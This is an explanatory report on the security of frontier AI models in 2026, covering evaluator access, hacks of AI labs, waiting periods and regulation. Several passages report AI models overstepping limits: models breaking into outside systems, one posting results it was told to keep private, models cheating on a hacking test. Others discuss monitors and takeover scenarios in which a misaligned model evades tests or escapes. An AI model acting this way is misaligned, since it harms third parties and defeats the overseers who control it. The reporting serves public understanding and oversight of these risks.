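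The theft still shows how much someone could do with an evaluator's key to an unreleased model. At $30 per million tokens, the price of GPT-5.6 Sol's output, $600,000 buys 20 billion tokens. That much output could help train a copy of the model, even without the weights. A low limit on each key would reduce the danger, but testers already complain that such limits prevent large tests.

Other intruders targeted the companies directly. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal code repository in less than 72 hours, starting with a malicious image on its public developer forum. They spent less than $3,000 on AI, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). Source code can reveal how a company builds its models, but it doesn't contain the trained model.

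In October, the startup Cathedral said it had hacked Anthropic. The startup's staff had tried for a few days without success, then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says the agents reached material including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Infobae reports that some of those messages concerned Anthropic's most advanced models.

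Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached source code or weights and had exaggerated the danger. Anthropic also said that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity and that it had cut off Cathedral's access the same day. Cathedral sells cyber services and benefits from alarming reports, but Alex Stamos, a security specialist who reviewed the findings for *The Washington Post*, thought Cathedral had found something big.

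In OpenAI's other incident that autumn, the company found a recording device on 30 September plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. If the charge is true, he was trying to listen to executives' conversations, which could include the abilities and launch dates of unreleased models.

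None of these incidents showed signs that anyone had taken model weights. An older case may have been more serious. TIME's *Exclusive Report* of April 2025 describes research by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which learned that somebody had attacked a top US technology company's AI data centre and stolen intellectual property. Gladstone did not name the company or say whether the stolen material included weights, and nothing in the account suggests that an evaluator was involved.

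The lack of a documented theft is only moderately reassuring, since a competent spy would try to stay unnoticed and a company might not announce a loss. But evaluators seldom have a copy of the model's weights that could be stolen. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that evaluators who do get the weights tend to have close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. The researchers know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

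### Protecting the model during a test

In 2024, RAND identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. It recommended that companies keep copies of the weights in few places, let fewer people reach them, watch for disloyal insiders and hire outsiders to test the defences. Few companies had put this advice into practice when it was published, but RAND thought they could do all of it within a year.

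OpenAI and Anthropic have taken some steps to protect their models from theft. By 2025, OpenAI kept much of its technology on isolated systems and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them. It had also restricted what staff knew. People working on its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared offices. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts that could reach its weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Blocking outgoing traffic helps because a thief who has found the weights still has to get a very large file out.

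Stronger security would slow the companies down. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the *Financial Times* that they would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more closely and restrict what employees can see. Researchers who can't easily share code or results take longer to improve a model. These delays come from protecting the weights at the company, so they would remain even if it stopped using outside testers.

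The simplest way to guard against the testers themselves is to give them only an interface to the model. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations. White-box access lets the tester examine everything and fine-tune the model.

Black-box access is quick to arrange and keeps the weights safe, but tests that rely on it can miss dangerous abilities that fine-tuning would bring out, as ARC's tests of GPT-4 may have done. Testers who can see a model's internal activity can also attack its safeguards more effectively. A company can compromise by offering structured access, which lets testers run some of these deeper tests through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. Company staff have to build and supervise the interface, and those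 who can are often busy with the launch.

Testers can also come to the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries protect such visits with on-site reading rooms, escorts, background checks and temporary accounts that expire automatically. The company can also have testers work in what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls clean rooms, isolated digital environments where people can study sensitive material with less risk of a leak. Visiting testers lose time to travel and supervision, and they may not be able to bring their own software. A small organisation also can't easily work at two companies' offices in the same week.

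Classified facilities give stronger protection against spies and let officials use classified information in their tests. But only people with security clearances can work there, and clearances often take months, so a company that needs one more biologist for a two-week test may not be able to get one cleared in time. Other evaluators may never see the results and can't check them. Governments can avoid some of the delay by clearing people long before a model arrives.

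Evaluators also have to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for what METR knows, from public information to facts that only a small group of its staff may know. This limits what one careless or disloyal employee can reveal, but a colleague who could help interpret a strange result may not be allowed to see it.

Testers must also keep the model from reaching outside systems. In July 2026, a model under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to keep unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards in sealed test environments, normally without internet access. Evaluators must check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation and monitor the model throughout, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

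The same isolation makes it harder for a thief to reach the model, but it also keeps testers from seeing some behaviour. UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and in August it reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A test without internet access would have prevented these actions, but it could not have shown that the model would take them.

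### Hiding the questions as well as the weights

Testing a model through an interface protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. The developer can read every question the evaluator sends, which is why METR wants a guarantee that nobody will store its private tasks. An evaluator would not need this guarantee if it ran the model on its own computers, but the developer would then have to give it the model's weights.

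Trask and colleagues tested a way to keep both the developer's model weights and the evaluator's questions secret. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the cloud company running the machine can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside, and the developer and the evaluator each check that it matches the software they agreed on. They then send in the weights and the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down.

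The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private safety questions from MLCommons, an organisation that builds AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute used the method on the same model with its own secret questions about harmful content. A 2024 trial with UK AISI and Anthropic used only GPT-2 and five questions. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, so the encryption itself should hardly lengthen a test.

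The method still requires trust, because a flaw in the enclave's software could expose either side's secrets, and so could the cloud company and the chip maker if they worked together. This was a more serious concern for the evaluators in the pilot, where Google owned both the model and the cloud, than it would be on a neutral company's machines. The pilot also used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a test of a frontier agent that works for many hours would be much harder to run this way.

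Evaluators need only the overall score when a test is a set of questions with known answers, but METR has to read transcripts to find out whether a model cheated. Releasing those transcripts to the evaluator would reveal more about the model, and releasing them to the developer would reveal the tasks. Enclaves could therefore make the quickest tests more secure without solving the problem for the slower ones.

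### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who can reach a model only through an interface can't answer questions about how the company uses it internally. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control".

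By early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what these evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

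One proposed precaution was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. This takes up the employees' time, and staff may be less frank when a colleague is listening. Another proposal was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. METR can send different people to each company if the rule applies only to individuals. If it applies to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose comparisons by people who know both.

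Trade secrets are hard to separate from safety information. For example, a company may not want rivals to know how it trained a model to reason, but an evaluator needs to know this to judge how far to trust the model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues argue that such information helps evaluators find blind spots and check a company's claims, and that companies can manage most of the risk of sharing it with contracts, access controls and secure rooms.

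Restrictions can also make an investigation take longer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the July breach. They needed six days over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted some non-public information from their report. The two groups said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but that fear of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted it. That September, more than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

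Anthropic then gave METR better terms, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

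Most evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are doing good things but have not kept the full promise of employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to hide. The ban on seeing the architecture supports his view. The ban may be a sensible compromise while METR studies how Anthropic uses and monitors its models, but it would be a serious gap if a new design changed how a model reasons.

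Embedded evaluators could steal more than testers who have only an interface, but they can also find weaknesses that thieves would use. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*, which dates the report to March 2026. Another three-week exercise at OpenAI found weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

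Evaluators also add few people to those a company already has to trust. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that spies might get jobs there under false names and that outsiders might pressure its staff, CBS News reports. At a hypothetical company with 3,000 employees, six embedded evaluators would increase the number of possible insiders by 0.2%. If only 60 employees can see the same systems as the evaluators, the increase is 10%, so which systems the evaluators can reach matters more than how many weeks they stay.

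## Anthropic's delays of November 2026 and the proposed waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he listed several delays that the company had imposed on itself. He also asked for a law that would make every leading company wait before using a much stronger new model to build the next one. He had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

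News reports mixed up Anthropic's two delays. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not begun to train, and the pause in releases has no published end date. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports the training delay under a headline about a release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six weeks to a model whose public release Anthropic had paused.

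| Delay | What has to wait | Until when | What can go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pretraining of the next model | January 2027 at the earliest | Smaller research projects |
| Release | General release of some new frontier models | Anthropic's misuse filters are good enough | Sales of models already released |
| Research use | Using a new frontier model to make future models more capable | 14 days after its training ends | Safety, security and alignment work |

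### What each delay is for

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

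In the months before the essay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computing clusters that few people can access, and it is revising its training data and reinforcement learning tasks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It makes sense to do this work before pretraining, because a thief can steal a checkpoint as soon as one exists and better training data helps only if it is ready in time for training.

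The training delay costs Anthropic no sales until the next model comes out late. By the formula from the Mythos case, a six-week delay would defer between $0.7 billion and $3.7 billion in revenue at the late October rate of $219 million a day. Daily revenue may be higher by the launch. But the launch may slip by less than six weeks if starting work on safeguards early saves time at the end, when they would otherwise be the only thing holding up the release.

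Amodei wrote that Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause in releases immediately costs Anthropic revenue from customers who would pay for the withheld models. But the company still had a recent flagship to sell, having released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It could also give a newer model to vetted partners, as it did with Mythos Preview, because the pause covers only general release.

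Amodei also said that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Most reports omitted this delay.

The 14-day wait begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic will keep the model out of capabilities research, the work of making later models stronger. Staff can still use it for safety and security research if the company has found it safe to use internally. The wait does not stop Anthropic from selling the model, so a customer could in principle use it for AI research before Anthropic's own researchers are allowed to.

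The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which then build better ones. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let this happen without human involvement. He writes that current AI can't do it but may be able to soon. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows the loop and gives people time to study a model before it starts work on its successor. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

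### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise isn't clear evidence that investors reward caution, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, and funds that track those indexes had to buy it whatever Amodei wrote. The shares were up only about 8% in early trading, so roughly half of the rise came later in the day, closer to the time when index funds buy. But other traders may have bought early because they knew the funds would follow, so the timing doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the essay.

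The training delay was also already public. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had disclosed in its IPO filing, five weeks before the essay, that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. One new detail in the essay was Amodei's statement that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which it could build faster with Claude. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday then fell. Investors may have taken the statement as a sign of how much Claude could earn, but the falls show at most that they did not expect the delays to do Anthropic serious damage.

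### Why waiting is moving inside the company

Companies use their new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). A test that ends just before the public launch comes too late to prevent problems during this internal use.

METR made this argument early, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It wrote that staff could misuse a powerful model, that the model could act against its developer's wishes, and that a thief could steal the weights even if the company was only storing them. METR wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous abilities earlier. In July 2026, Marius Hobbhahn said, out of the same concern, that the weeks before release may be the wrong time for safety tests.

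OpenAI had supplied two examples that month. On 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it disclosed that a model trained for long tasks had misbehaved during limited use by staff, in ways that its pre-release tests had not caught. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI had told the model to keep some test results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards and a stronger unreleased model had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face while cheating on a hacking test.

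The public had no access to either unreleased model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the break-in to a new aeroplane falling on people during a test flight. A longer review before public release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the harm happened during testing.

A model used inside a company could also do harm that nobody notices at first. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. Transformer notes that a misaligned model in that position could hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards useless ideas. If it weakened the safety tests for its successor, the next model might have the same faults and a better chance of hiding them.

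Research speed is a separate reason to wait, because a company can use a model to develop the next one sooner even if it hasn't released the model to any customers. METR attributed about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to the company's use of AI. By Anthropic's measure, Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February.

### Can a delay in release make things worse?

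For this reason, some people who worry about AI taking control object to delaying only public release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in July 2026 for AI Futures Notes, makes the case in detail. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The post argues that because a company uses one model to develop the next, a misaligned model that takes over most of that research can shape the goals of a successor strong enough to seize power. By the time anyone tests the successor for public release, it may be able to pass the tests dishonestly or escape.

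On this view, delaying a release does little about the main danger and has drawbacks. It widens the gap between what a company can do and what the public knows AI can do. Fewer people get to study the model or defend themselves with it, and more power stays with the company. The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

The author concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, which was Anthropic's reason for holding Mythos back. Public release also lets other companies use the model for their own AI research, which the author calls plausibly the biggest counterargument. Releasing Mythos immediately would have taken away its partners' head start on criminals. But the argument about takeover is stronger for a model that can do most of an AI researcher's work.

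For such models, the post suggests that companies reverse the usual order and release a model publicly before using it for internal AI research. Whether Anthropic's new rules would do this depends on whether the delay before research use is longer than the delay before public release. Suppose Anthropic's staff may use a model for research 14 days after training ends, and the public gets it after 60 days. Researchers would then have the model 46 days before the public. If the law required a 90-day wait before research use, the public would have the model 30 days before researchers could use it to help develop its successors.

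### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI had to pause staff access to the long-running model that summer. It built new tests from the failures it had seen and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. It restored access for some staff only after making these changes.

The Hugging Face break-in led to the two-week pause in certain frontier training. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, 38 days after disclosing the incident. ITPro reported that Anthropic interrupted its model testing that summer after cyber incidents, then resumed it with tighter security. Anthropic decided to postpone training that autumn.

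Unlike the November delay, these interruptions followed failures, so the companies had little time to plan other work for their chips. Planning is harder when nobody has yet seen what could go wrong, and OpenAI's existing tests had missed the failures that made it pause.

OpenAI later made stopping points part of its normal process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and use by outsiders, and requires a safety review before each new stage. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models regularly try to break out of the isolated systems. OpenAI also wrote that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. These reviews have no fixed length, so a model with good results can go ahead the same day, whereas Anthropic's 14-day wait applies whatever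 the results.

### From 10 days to nine months

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait than the one Anthropic has adopted. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the abilities of future models. Work on safety would be exempt, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait is one of five principles in his outline, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

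Another principle would require companies to assess the risks at the start of training and of internal use, and would let officials block either one, as well as release. This goes much further than the 30-day review of June 2026, which gives the government no power to block anything. Amodei would rather stop models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards than limit computing power, because the first approach gives companies a reason to build better safeguards. He did not propose values for the ability thresholds, but suggested that they could be set by CAISI, which press reports now call the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

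Anna Wang has proposed a fixed wait of 10 days, rising to 90, that begins once a developer has filed a checkpoint's fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights. Any change to the weights changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The AI Futures Project has proposed a wait of nine months.

To compare the proposals, suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days and cannot work on the next one until the wait is over. The last column assumes that each model still takes 90 days of work, so the wait is added to those 90 days.

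| Wait | Share of a 90-day cycle | Time from one model to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 11% | 100 days |
| 14 days | 16% | 104 days |
| 60 days | 67% | 150 days |
| 90 days | 100% | 180 days |
| Nine months (270 days) | 300% | 360 days |

With a 14-day wait, the company could still produce three or four models a year. With a 90-day wait it would produce two, and with a nine-month wait only one.

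Researchers would keep using the previous model during a waiting period, as Anthropic's will during its 14 days, so the amount of progress lost depends on how much the new model would speed up their work. A 60-day wait loses about five and a half days of progress if the new model would make research 10% faster, and 30 days if it would double the speed. A waiting period therefore slows a company most after a big jump in ability, which is when people most need time to understand the new model. It has little effect on small upgrades, which Amodei's proposed law would exempt.

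If the company still finished a model every 90 days, a nine-month wait would keep its researchers working with a model three generations old. The wait would be hard to enforce because the temptation to use the newer models would grow with every launch.

A wait of 60 to 90 days could also give testers time to build new scenarios for a model that recognises the old ones. Fourteen days would probably be too short for that. But a wait helps only if someone uses it for testing. Amodei's proposed law would require outside tests in addition to the wait, while Anthropic's 14-day rule only keeps the model away from capabilities research.

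Some critics think even the legal wait Amodei proposes is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI will be beyond human control after six more generations of Claude. He chose six only for illustration and thinks the real number may be smaller. Six waits of 14 days would delay the loss of control by 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, and nine-month waits by four and a half years. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer legal wait until its competitors have to. He argues that a company that believes it may destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its competitors do.

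Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes powerful AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if that belief was wrong.

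### Would anyone know if Anthropic didn't wait?

Outsiders can't check most of these delays. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining schedule, and that the company decides for itself when its security is good enough to start. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic changed its schedule, because a false statement in an IPO filing carries legal risk.

The 14-day rule is harder to check because it depends on what staff use a model for, and safety work is often hard to distinguish from capabilities work. For example, training a model to follow long instructions more faithfully makes it better aligned and also more useful for AI research. Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety, although Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge this. METR's staff inside the company might be able to do so if they could see a record of every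 job that used the new model.

Wang's fingerprints would solve part of the problem, because a developer that has filed one can't later pretend that it finished the checkpoint earlier or that a different model waited. But a fingerprint doesn't show what staff did with the model in the meantime, and a company could use a checkpoint it never filed. A rule would also have to cover further training of a filed model, since even a little changes the fingerprint. Companies might put off fixing faults if every change restarted the wait, but if no change did, they could file an early checkpoint and train a much stronger model while the time ran.

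Legal requirements don't guarantee honest reports either. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping its own separate policy. He worries that a company could meet the rules and still tell regulators little in its risk report.

### Rivals, regulators and newcomers

Critics also pointed out that Google was not waiting. Freedom Bunker reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. If Google continues at that pace, Anthropic could lose about half of a three-month lead by waiting six weeks. This is the best argument for a law, because if every US company has to wait, their order stays the same. The law would not bind Chinese companies, so Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to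 allow more caution than Amodei proposes.

Officials could also misuse the power to block models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objects that Amodei explains at length how to control AI but doesn't say how to keep regulators in check. The risk is realistic, because the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 in June without explaining its security concern in detail.

Amodei's answer is that officials should have to follow clear procedures. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which became public in October, would have let only the Commerce Department ask for a model to be stopped. The department would have needed a federal judge's agreement and would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. These requirements would protect companies well against arbitrary orders,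 but they would make the law useless for a routine waiting period, which has to begin before anyone can show an imminent danger. A law could instead make the basic wait automatic and let a company appeal to a judge if officials extended it.

The draft bill would also have overridden some state rules on risk reports and outside evaluation. In the November essay, Amodei asks for a federal law that lets states go further in most areas. Tech Trenches considers the bill a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic wants, though two days after the bill's full text appeared, an Anthropic policy official had promised to revise the part that overrides state rules.

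Le Pogam and Tech Trenches also warn that strict rules favour companies that are already rich. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion and can easily pay for tests, evaluators and lawyers, which a company trying to catch up would have to pay for with much less money. Amodei's outline exempts smaller companies that are far from the frontier, but a company would lose that exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

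The waiting period itself could instead narrow the leader's advantage if the law defined "significantly greater capabilities" relative to the best existing models. A company that was catching up could then use its new model for research at once, while the leader would have to wait 60 to 90 days after each big advance. If the law compared each model with the same company's previous one, the company catching up would have to wait too, and probably more often than the leader, because companies that are catching up tend to make bigger jumps.
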